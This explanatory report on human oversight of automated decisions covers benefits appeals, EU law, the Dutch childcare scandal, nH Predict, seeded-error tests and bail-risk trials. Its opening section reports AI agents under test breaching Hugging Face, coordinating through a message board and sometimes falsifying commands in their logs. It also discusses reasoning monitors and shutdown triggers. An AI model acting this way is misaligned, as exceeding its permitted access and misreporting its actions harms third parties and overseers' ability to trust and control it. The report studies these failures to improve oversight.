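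Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security signals, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. Staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They had to switch to a model on their own computers because the commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack data. An organisation that plans to investigate incidents with AI should test whether its model will accept such material.

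OpenAI had monitors that read the reasoning an agent writes as it works, but was not running them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but OpenAI made the estimate itself, after using lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of such behaviour. METR did not check the claim, because OpenAI's response was outside the scope of its investigation.

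An earlier alert would not necessarily have led anyone to stop the agents. On 27 June an alert worked, and responders traced it to the right test and found the message board, but the test continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The staff seem to have had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, since they could advise on stopping the run, but they did not understand what they were looking at. A rule that unauthorised internet access stops a test would not have required them to understand it.

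OpenAI has since paused some training and changed how it responds to alerts. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. In its technical report, OpenAI also promises to decide who may pause a run and who may approve restarting it.

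AI agents can do a lot in the time it takes people to respond to an alert. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and up to an hour could pass before a pause. In July, more than 50 agents joined the main message board and sent over 1,000 messages within a few hours of its first message. OpenAI is therefore working on a system that ends a test if nobody answers the alert, and eventually wants software to handle severe cases on its own. People would then set the shutdown triggers in advance and decide afterwards whether to restart.

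Investigators also struggled to establish what the agents had done. METR's researchers had about 1,300 records of individual runs, each so long that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had falsified some of the commands it appeared to have run, though only on a small scale. An organisation that relies on logs should therefore keep a separate record that the agent cannot change.

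## Giving affected people notice, reasons and a way to contest

Logs help an organisation investigate its own system, but the people the system decides about rarely see them. If a claimant's partner has moved out but the benefits office's records still include his income, even a diligent caseworker may confirm a wrong refusal unless somebody asks the claimant, who could easily correct the mistake.

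### Why a reviewer inside the office is not enough

The caseworker who reviews a claim acts for the office. The claimant didn't choose her, may not know she exists and can't tell her what to look for. Careful review makes a wrong refusal less likely, but it gives the claimant no power over the decision. To have that power, she needs five things:

1. *Notice*: she learns what the office has decided, that an AI system contributed, and how long she has to respond.
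2. *Usable reasons*: she learns which facts and which rule led to the result.
3. *A chance to add facts*: she can correct the record or explain something no form asks about.
4. *A fresh decision*: someone who didn't make the first decision looks again and has the authority to change it.
5. *A remedy*: she gets the money she is owed, and the office corrects its records so that the same error doesn't recur next month.

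People need reasons before they contest a decision. A claimant who doesn't know why the office refused her can't tell which facts to add, and without new facts a second caseworker will probably reach the same result.

Contact with claimants also helps the overseers. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals' ability to oversee AI depends on their relationships with other people, including those affected by their decisions. A caseworker who never hears from claimants would have trouble learning that the system often fails to register that a claimant's partner has left.

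### Rights under the GDPR and the AI Act

When a decision is solely automated, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These rights apply only if the decision is based on a contract or on the person's consent. If a law authorises the decision, as it probably would for a benefits office, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

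Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to ask a deployer to explain an AI system's role in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions that the deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, even if a caseworker has the final say. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

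| What the claimant needs | GDPR, for solely automated decisions | AI Act, for decisions using a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The office must tell her about the automated decision-making | The office must tell her that it uses the system (Article 26(11)) |
| Reasons | Meaningful information about the logic involved (Article 15(1)(h)) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) |
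| A chance to add facts | A right to express her view (Article 22(3), contract or consent only) | None |
| A fresh decision | Human intervention and a right to contest (Article 22(3), contract or consent only) | None |
| A remedy | Court action and compensation (Articles 79 and 82) | A complaint to the supervising authority (Article 85) |

If a deployer adds a meaningful human reviewer, Article 22 no longer covers its decisions, and the people affected lose the right it gives them to contest those decisions. Someone rejected by a careless reviewer can therefore have fewer rights under these two laws than someone rejected by a machine alone. National law usually lets people appeal benefits decisions anyway, but rejected job applicants often have no appeal.

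### What counts as an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The SCHUFA judgment had already treated such scores as automated decisions in some cases. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the judgment did not settle how much information people should get about the scores.

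The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It can't avoid this duty by arguing that the system is too complex. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

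An understandable explanation can still be false, and CK had reason to suspect that hers was. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. This material would help a specialist check the explanation, but it may contain trade secrets or other people's data. A company that claims it does must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't bar access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austria's did.

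CK won a final judgment in Austria in October 2019. More than five years later, the EU court's ruling sent the case back to a court in Vienna to decide exactly what she should receive.

The benefits office can avoid such disputes by giving the claimant, in the refusal letter, the same kind of checkable explanation that its caseworkers need: "We counted your monthly income as €1,480. The limit is €1,400. With an income of €1,400 or less, you would have qualified." If the office explains only when she asks, she loses time to prepare an appeal, because the GDPR normally gives the office a month to answer. If she has six weeks to appeal and asks on the first day, she may have only two weeks left when the answer arrives.

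This kind of explanation works well for a fixed income limit but less well for a score built from 20 factors, because many different changes could have reversed the result and the claimant may not be able to tell which factor is wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a model to give applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used Dutch citizenship as one of its indicators, and called this discriminatory. According to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

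Parents knew even less. The authority stopped payments and asked for evidence, often without explaining what was missing or what the parents had done wrong. Some parents who asked for their files received pages almost entirely blacked out. Parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare fee, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros.

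Appeals didn't fix this, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. Even judges who looked at a case afresh applied the rule that had caused the harm. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, "Unprecedented Injustice", in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The government promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, but some families had already lost their homes. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

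A better model would not have prevented all of this, because the authority's fraud teams also targeted whole childminding agencies and the parents who used them, and the repayment rule applied regardless of how a case had been selected. But if the authority had given parents clear reasons, many could have sent the missing document before their debts grew.

### Few appeals, and most of them successful

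Medicare is the American public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. About 33 million people receive it through Medicare Advantage plans, run by private insurers that require advance approval for many expensive treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the latest figures on how often patients challenge a refusal. The figures cover all decisions on advance approval, whether or not an algorithm played a part.

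| Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | |
|---|---|
| Decisions | 52.8 million |
| Refused in full or in part | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Share of refusals appealed | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded in full or in part | 80.7% |

The insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals, or 9% of the total, and about 3.6 million went unchallenged. The share of all refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about 9%, if every unchallenged refusal was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong. The data don't support the conclusion that it was about 80%. Even these limits assume that every reversal corrected an error and that every failed appeal deserved to fail. KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked required documents, in which case the insurer could have been right to refuse at first.

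Suppose the benefits office refuses 2,000 claims in a month and 300 of those refusals are wrong, an error rate of 15%. If 10% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and nobody else does, there are 30 appeals. If 24 of them succeed, the success rate is 80%. If another 30 people whom the office rightly refused also appeal, and all of them lose, the success rate falls to 40%, although the error rate is still 15%.

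People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the success rate of appeals higher than the overall error rate. But people can also fail to appeal a wrong refusal because they are ill, confused by the letter or afraid of the office. The American figures don't show a simple pattern, since patients of the insurer Kaiser appealed the smallest share of refusals (1.6%) but also had the lowest success rate (51%). Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals. To find the error rate, an office has to re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those nobody challenged.

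### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The distinction between an error rate and a success rate matters in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the insurer that refused the largest share of requests in 2024 (12.8%). The plaintiffs are patients and the estates of patients who needed nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off payment for this care. The tool predicts how long a patient will need care by comparing her with six million others in a database.

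The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions. They also allege that employees refused to give patients the tool's reports because the information was proprietary. If so, patients were not given reasons they could contest in an appeal.

The complaint also claims that the tool has a 90% error rate, based on an allegation that more than 90% of refusals are reversed on appeal. For the reasons above, that reversal rate can't establish an error rate. The claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal comes from a study of a different market, the insurance plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. The tool may still be inaccurate, but these figures don't show how inaccurate.

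UnitedHealth Group denies that the nH Predict tool decides anything. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as a way to plan care and prepare for a patient's discharge. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar staff, can approve care, but only doctors can refuse it. The company says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. It acknowledges that coordinators use the predictions to help set dates for reviewing whether care is still necessary. The tool could therefore affect when a patient faces a possible refusal, even if the doctor never sees the prediction.

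In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two contract claims to continue, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on how it developed, used and supervised the tool, and on how it evaluated staff. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the tool and the company behind it in 2019. The timing suggests that the tool may have contributed to the increase, but a new contractor also took over the reviews that year.

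The court has not decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the main allegations and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action.

In the two sides' *Joint Status Report* (2025), UnitedHealth also argues that the plaintiffs failed to complete the mandatory appeals process. Both sides agree that this process has five stages, from the insurer up to the Medicare Appeals Council. A patient in a nursing facility has to decide whether to go home or pay for the bed herself long before the fifth stage.

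### Reaching people who don't appeal

In the benefits office, 30 of the 300 wrongly refused claimants appeal and 24 succeed, so 276 wrong refusals remain. Even if all 30 appeals succeeded, 270 would remain. If twice as many of these claimants appealed and the success rate stayed the same, 48 refusals would be corrected. The office should therefore first make appealing easier, for instance by accepting appeals by telephone and printing the phone number beside the reasons for refusal.

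The office could prevent more wrong refusals by calling claimants before it refuses their claims. Ten-minute calls about all 2,000 planned refusals would take 333 hours a month, or 11% of the caseworkers' time. If caseworkers found the mistake in half of the 300 wrong cases this way, they would prevent 150 wrong refusals, about six times as many as appeals correct. The figure of one half is a guess, and the office would have to test it on a few hundred claims first.

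Successful appeals can also help people who never complained. If several of the 24 people who won their appeals had been refused because the system counted a former partner's income, the office can search for other refusals with the same cause and reopen them.

Timing is harder to fix, because a claimant who wins after three months may already have lost her flat. The office could keep paying existing benefits until it decides the appeal, but it would then have to recover money from people who lose. It should do so in small instalments, since sudden demands for large repayments caused much of the harm in the Netherlands.

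### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

Some people would want a person to decide their case even if a machine made fewer mistakes. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) discusses three reasons for involving people: they may catch errors, they can bear responsibility, and they can show empathy. If the machine is more accurate, the first reason is much weaker.

An organisation can compensate a victim and be deterred by a penalty without having a person decide each case. This weakens the argument from responsibility, which is that a person can answer for a decision, while a machine can't pay compensation or be deterred. Putting a caseworker's name on the decision may even help the organisation avoid blame, as Elish warned.

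To illustrate empathy, Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who talks to a pupil with poor marks and learns that he has a learning disability or cares for his siblings. The teacher can then extend the pupil's deadlines or find him support, while applying a fixed standard would only penalise him. The pupil is helped partly by the teacher's sympathy and partly by the new facts. An appeal that lets people add facts could provide much of the same benefit after a machine's decision, but only if the rules give someone the power to make an exception.

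Another argument is that treating a person as a set of data is disrespectful even if the decision is correct. Someone who loses her income may reasonably want to put her case to a person who can understand it and could decide otherwise.

The objection is that showing this respect leads to more wrong decisions for other claimants. If caseworkers alone get 8% of claims wrong and the system gets 5% wrong, having people decide all 10,000 claims each month causes 300 more errors a month. Some people will lose their homes because of those errors, and a polite hearing does little to make up for that. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve people better than a right to a human one.

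The case for a human decision depends largely on whether the question has a correct answer. It is weak for a question such as whether an income exceeds €1,400, if the system gets the answer right more often than officials do. But there may be no settled answer to whether a family's hardship is exceptional, so a system's "accuracy" may only measure how well it reproduces earlier officials' judgments. People have a much stronger claim to a human decision in such cases.

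The objection also depends on appeals to correct the machine's mistakes, but even a good appeals process can't help the 90% of wrongly refused claimants who never use it. An organisation that relies on this argument should first show that people can and do appeal.

The office could also let claimants choose whether a person or the system decides their claim. If 1,000 of the 10,000 chose a person, and their claims were no harder than the rest, caseworkers would get 80 wrong, while the system would have got 50 wrong. The 30 extra errors would fall on people who had chosen a human decision, so the office would have to tell claimants both error rates before they chose.

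## Testing whether the oversight works

The benefits office must measure how often its caseworkers and its system get claims wrong before it can tell claimants. It also has to find out whether caseworkers who check the system do better than the system alone.

### A control on paper, in operation and in effect

Many organisations have a policy that people will review AI outputs. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, such a policy does not specify who the reviewer is, what she sees, how much time she has or whether she can reject an output without penalty. The article distinguishes between the stated control, the mechanism that makes it operate and the records of its operation. Auditors have long made a similar distinction between a control's design, implementation and operating effectiveness.

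A control can operate as intended and still not reduce harm, which Gaube and colleagues expect oversight to do. Records of reviews can't show whether harm has fallen.

| Level | Evidence in the benefits office | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists on paper | A policy that caseworkers review every recommended refusal | They may have no time to do it |
| The control operates | Logs of opened files, first answers and overrides | The overrides may add more errors than they remove |
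| The control reduces harm | Fewer wrongful refusals than without review, in a fair comparison | The office may have overlooked other harms, such as delay |

A careless office can log 10,000 approvals as easily as a careful one, so a log doesn't prove that oversight has an effect. Managers may still be tempted to present logs as proof, because logs are easy to collect.

### Why override rates mislead

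The rushed caseworkers from the earlier example overrode 485 recommendations, but 285 of those overrides were mistakes. A manager who compared only the total number of overrides with the system's 500 errors might wrongly think that the caseworkers had caught nearly all the errors.

| Caseworkers | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 485 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| Less rushed, as in the first example | 395 | 300 | 95 | 295 |
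| Choosing claims to override at random | 485 | 24 | 461 | 937 |
| Overriding only when the system is wrong | 485 | 485 | 0 | 15 |

The same 485 overrides can leave 15 errors or 937, depending on how many are right, so the share of overrides that are right is a more useful measure than their number. Each right override removes an error and each wrong one adds an error, so review reduces the total only if more than half are right. Among the rushed caseworkers, 41% of overrides were right. If a missed error does three times the harm of a wrong override, review does more good than harm as long as more than a quarter of overrides are right.

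The office can estimate this share by having experienced staff decide a random sample of the overridden claims again, without seeing the recommendation or the override. But this won't show how many errors caseworkers missed. If they made only ten overrides a month, all of them right, they would pass and still leave 490 errors uncorrected.

Low override rates are just as ambiguous. Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again, and police choose protection measures based on its score. The EDPS cites an external audit that found officers followed the system in 95% of cases. The auditor, Eticas, concludes in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm.

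As with the Durham police tool, frequent agreement alone can't support that conclusion. Suppose the score is too low in 50 of 1,000 cases and officers raise 50 scores. They follow the system 95% of the time whether they correct all 50 errors or raise 50 other scores and correct none. The reported figure may also be old, since AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study. Eticas had offered the Spanish ministry a free internal audit several times without result, so it had to study the system from outside.

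Individual cases show that police sometimes accept a score that is too low. The Star's *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who reported her husband to police in Madrid in 2022. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions, the system rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband later killed her. To learn how often this happens, researchers would have to follow women at every risk level. Even then, high scores would be hard to judge, because women with high scores get more protection, which may prevent attacks.

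### Seeded errors

The office can find out what caseworkers miss by placing known errors among the claims they review and counting how many they catch. Airports use a similar method called threat image projection. Software shows X-ray screeners realistic but fictional threat items at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows them whether they caught each one.

The EDPS says that this keeps screeners attentive and helps them learn, but it gives no figures for either effect. Both effects are plausible, but they would mean that the method changes the performance it measures. Screeners who expect fictional threats may search harder, so the measured detection rate holds only while the seeding continues. It also covers only the kinds of threat that the test includes.

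Suppose the benefits office seeds 100 errors and caseworkers catch 40. If p is the share caught and n the number of seeds, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

That gives 40% plus or minus 9.6 percentage points, or roughly 30% to 50%. Halving the width of this interval takes four times as many seeds. If caseworkers caught 160 of 400 seeds, for example, the interval would run from about 35% to 45%.

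Whether 100 seeded errors are enough depends on what the office has to decide. If caseworkers wrongly change 3% of correct recommendations, their review reduces the total number of errors only if they catch more than 57% of the system's mistakes. An interval of 30% to 50% for the catch rate rules that out. If a missed error counts three times as much as a wrongly changed recommendation, they need to catch only 19%, and the same interval is enough to justify keeping the review.

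A hundred seeds are far too few to judge individual caseworkers. Each of the 20 would see five, and one who caught two of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. If detection rates vary a lot between caseworkers, the interval for the whole office should also be wider than the formula gives.

*Unrepresentative seeds.* A larger sample doesn't help if the mix of seeded errors differs from the mix of real ones. Misread payslips are easy to invent, so 80 of the office's 100 seeds might be misread figures and only 20 missing facts, such as a partner who has moved out. If caseworkers catch 45% of the misread figures and 20% of the missing facts, the measured detection rate is 40%. But if half of the system's real errors involve missing facts, the true rate is 32.5%.

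The office should therefore copy errors that its audits have found, in the proportions in which they occur. The seeds will still leave out errors that auditors can't see. Caseworkers may also recognise a seed by an old date or a familiar name. They can't telephone an invented claimant, so unless a colleague answers in the claimant's place, seeds test only whether caseworkers can find errors in the documents.

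*Protecting real claimants.* An X-ray screener who misses a fictional gun harms nobody, but a caseworker who misses a seeded refusal could leave a real person without money. The safest seeds are copies of closed claims with changed names and dates. Altering the recommendation on a live claim would be more realistic, but the office should do so only if

- a senior caseworker has already decided the claim correctly;
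- the software prevents the seeded result from triggering a letter or payment;
- the claimant gets the real decision as soon as she otherwise would.

Whichever method it uses, the office needs a list of all seeds, held by someone who doesn't manage the caseworkers, and a daily check that none has entered the payment system. It should also exclude seeds from its error statistics and any data the provider uses to retrain the system. Caseworkers should know that some claims are seeds, but not which ones.

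### Dane County: judges with and without risk scores

An office can have a high detection rate and still not know whether its staff would have decided just as well without the system. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared judges' decisions with and without AI risk assessments. *Man and machine* describes it as the first field trial of how such assessments affect judicial decisions.

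Soon after an arrest, a judge in the county decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gives a separate warning for violent crime. It uses nine facts about the person's criminal history, along with age, but not race or gender. A formula combines the scores with local considerations to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

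In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) randomised whether the judge saw the assessment. A court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the number was even. Prosecutors couldn't manipulate the assignment, because only the employee knew the pending numbers. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the person's work and family.

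The random assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published results are interim and cover 1,891 people, about 40% of the enrolled cases. The researchers recorded whether each person missed a court date, committed a new crime or committed a new violent crime.

The researchers could not simply count the judge's mistakes, because nobody knows what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects the women with high VioGén scores. Randomisation partly solves it, as the trial's early counts of new crimes illustrate.

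| Decision and outcome | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge with scores (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one. In the table, the first mistake was 1.1 percentage points less common with scores. The second can't be observed directly, but because the groups are random, about the same share of each would have committed no crime on a signature bond. The share of people who got a signature bond and committed no crime was 0.7 points higher with scores, so the share who needlessly got cash bail was about 0.7 points lower. Counting both kinds, mistakes were about 1.7 points less common with scores,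 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison more carefully for all three outcomes and found no statistically significant change in either kind of mistake.

The scores did affect some decisions. The judge made the same choice as the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation, and in about 75.5% of cases after seeing it. Most of the agreement would have occurred anyway, so the second figure alone is not evidence that the judge relied heavily on the tool. The 95% figure for VioGén has no such baseline.

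The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could work out what it would have recommended in every case and calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. Even under the assumptions most favourable to the tool, following it automatically would have led to more needless cash bail. It would clearly have made more mistakes overall for violent crime, but this was less certain otherwise.

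The comparison also depends on how harmful each mistake is. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judge if needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who then failed to appear. For violent crime, they favoured the judge even if needless bail was only about a third as bad as a signature bond for someone who then committed a violent crime. At lower weights on needless bail, the data were inconclusive, and they did not favour the tool at any weight. When the researchers gave the language model Llama 3 the same facts as the tool, it was also harsher than the judge, but this is weak evidence about newer models.

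This is encouraging evidence for keeping humans in charge, since the judge protected some people from a tool that was too harsh. It is much weaker evidence for buying the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that showing scores only in the most extreme cases would reduce mistakes about new crimes by just one percentage point.

The trial took place in one county, and the researchers present the interim results as an illustration of their method. The same judge decided cases with and without scores, so what the judge learned from the tool could have affected decisions made without it. To reduce this risk, the researchers analysed only each person's first case in the study. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges to explore how biases in judges' behaviour could change the estimated effect. *Triage Score* (2026) compares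 the same three ways of deciding, using data from a Utah trial of the same tool.

The benefits office could copy the design by hiding the recommendation on odd-numbered claims. It would have an easier task than the researchers in Wisconsin, because staff can usually re-examine a refused claim and find out whether the claimant qualified.

### Allegheny County: staff who resisted wrong scores

The tool in Dane County worked as designed, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave staff wrong scores without their knowledge. The fault resembled a test in which errors are deliberately planted among real cases. Such a test would have been unethical there because the cases concerned possible child abuse and neglect.

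Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children are to be the subject of another report or to be removed from home. If the score for risk of removal was 18 or more, the screen labelled the report a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

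The fault set some facts about a family to zero before they reached the tool. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch on which staff had a real choice.

Staff did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they chose more of those with high scores. They investigated 71% of reports whose corrected score called for a mandatory investigation, up from 58%.

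They also resisted many of the wrong scores:

- When the screen showed a mandatory investigation, staff investigated 66% of reports. When it showed the label by mistake, they investigated 57%.
- When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of reports whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the others.
- When a report should have carried the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

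Staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff noticed overestimates, except among the highest scores, where staff investigated a somewhat smaller share of the overrated reports (57% versus 66%). Even there, most families whose scores were too high still faced an investigation.

The "true" score in this study is what the tool would have shown with the right data, which could still be a bad prediction. The results of the investigations staff chose to carry out are better evidence. In the 11-to-15 group, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. That suggests staff had recognised real problems. But the selective labels problem still applies, because nobody investigated the remaining families. The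 study also doesn't measure whether children came to less harm.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the resistance. Staff heard the call themselves, could look up the correct records, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. The screen also didn't explain the score, and an explanation might have persuaded them to skip the records. These reasons are plausible, but everyone worked under the same conditions, so the study can't show which of them mattered. New recruits who had never worked without the tool might have done worse. The study gives the benefits office a reason to keep the claimant's documents open beside the recommendation and to test newer caseworkers separately.

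### A test schedule for the benefits office

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as comparing a system's behaviour with benchmarks such as pre-defined thresholds. The office has to choose these thresholds itself, before it sees any results. In this schedule, the office weights wrongful refusals three times as heavily as other errors when it adds up harm.

| When | Test | Threshold | Action |
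|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Re-examine 1,000 claims that caseworkers decided without the system, and run the system on the same claims | The system alone does more harm than the caseworkers did | Don't launch |
| Before launch | Place 100 seeded errors among 400 correct past claims | Caseworkers catch fewer than 50 | Fix the screen or the training, then repeat the test |
| First month | Hide the recommendation on odd-numbered claims in the review queue; re-examine 500 odd and 500 even claims | Errors are at least 4 percentage points more common when caseworkers see it | Hide it on all claims until staff find the cause |
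| First month | Place 100 seeded errors in the live queue | Caseworkers catch fewer than 50 | Give them more time per claim and retrain them |
| First month and each quarter | Re-examine 100 random overrides | Fewer than 50 are right | Clarify the criteria for overriding |
| | | Fewer than 25 are right | Require a second caseworker to agree to each override |
| Each quarter | Place 300 seeded errors in the live queue, 100 a month | Caseworkers catch fewer than 165 | Find out which kinds of error they miss, and retest within a month |
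| Each quarter | Check the final decisions on the 1,300 claims in the weekly audits | They do more harm per claim than caseworkers did before launch | Return those types of claim to caseworkers |

The office expects its caseworkers to catch 60% of errors. If they do, they have about a 2% chance of catching fewer than 50 of 100 seeds. If they catch only 40% of errors, they have about a 3% chance of catching 50 or more. The quarterly test uses more seeds because it has to detect a smaller decline, from 60% to 50%.

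Caseworkers will probably do better in the seeded test before launch than in their daily work, because one test claim in five contains an error and they know they are being tested. Passing therefore doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors after launch, but caseworkers who fail the test are unlikely to do better with a full queue.

Hiding recommendations in the first month is useful even though the review screen already records each caseworker's answer before she sees the system's. A caseworker who knows that a recommendation is coming may take less care over her first answer, so on odd-numbered claims the screen should tell her at the start that none will follow. If about a tenth of decisions are wrong, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of four percentage points between the error rates of two groups of 500 decisions.

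Each re-examined claim takes 18 minutes and each seeded or test claim takes 37, so the work before launch takes about 600 hours, a fifth of one month's staff time. The first month takes about 390 hours and each later quarter about 215 (2.4% of available hours), not counting the weekly audits the stop plan already requires. The office should repeat the seeded test after every major software update, because the new version may make different mistakes.

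Training won't fix some failures. If caseworkers still catch fewer than half of the seeded errors after two attempts to improve the review, the office should stop relying on review as a safeguard. It can then use the system only for claims where the system is accurate enough without review, and have caseworkers decide the rest without a recommendation.

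## Assigning responsibility inside the organisation

A threshold in the benefits office's test schedule protects claimants only if somebody has to act when the results cross it. Suppose caseworkers catch fewer than half of the seeded errors for a second time. Karin Holt, the head of claims, could restrict the system, but she is also responsible for the backlog that would follow. The office needs to settle in advance who makes this decision and who can step in if that person doesn't act.

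In its guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) advises that the less people can oversee a system directly, the more checking and governance it needs.

### Seven working parts and their records

| Part | In the benefits office | Record that shows it works |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of systems | A list of every automated tool that affects claims, with its version and purpose | A half-yearly comparison with invoices and installed software finds nothing missing |
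| Risk classification | Written reasons for treating each tool as high-risk or not | A second person classifies a sample independently and reaches the same answers |
| Impact assessment before use | A study of whom the system could harm and how | A date before the first live claim, and a list of what the office changed as a result |
| Named owner | Holt answers for the claims system | Her signed decision, with a date, each time a test crosses a threshold |
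| Body that can refuse or suspend | A panel that includes a lawyer and a claimants' representative | Minutes of its refusals and conditions, and system logs showing that its suspensions took effect |
| Incident log | Every known failure, its cause and the repair | The month's successful appeals, upheld complaints and failed audits all appear in it |
| Route for staff warnings | Caseworkers can write to the panel without going through a manager | Each warning, the reply, and what happened afterwards to the person who gave it |

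Several of these checks need a second source, because nobody can tell from a list alone what is missing from it. If 24 claimants win their appeals in a month and the incident log contains nine of those cases, the office knows that 15 are missing.

A panel that has never refused a system may have seen only good proposals, or it may approve everything. To find out which, the office can check whether the panel's conditions ever changed a system or delayed a launch. If no caseworker has sent a warning in a year, an anonymous survey can show whether they had no concerns or were afraid to report them.

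Holt shouldn't chair the panel, since she would be judging her own system. One member should also have the power to suspend the system between meetings, until the panel can discuss the problem. After the software fault imagined in the stop plan, the system makes 50 extra wrong recommendations each working day. If Holt didn't stop it and the panel met once a month, the system could make about 1,000 of them before the panel discussed the fault.

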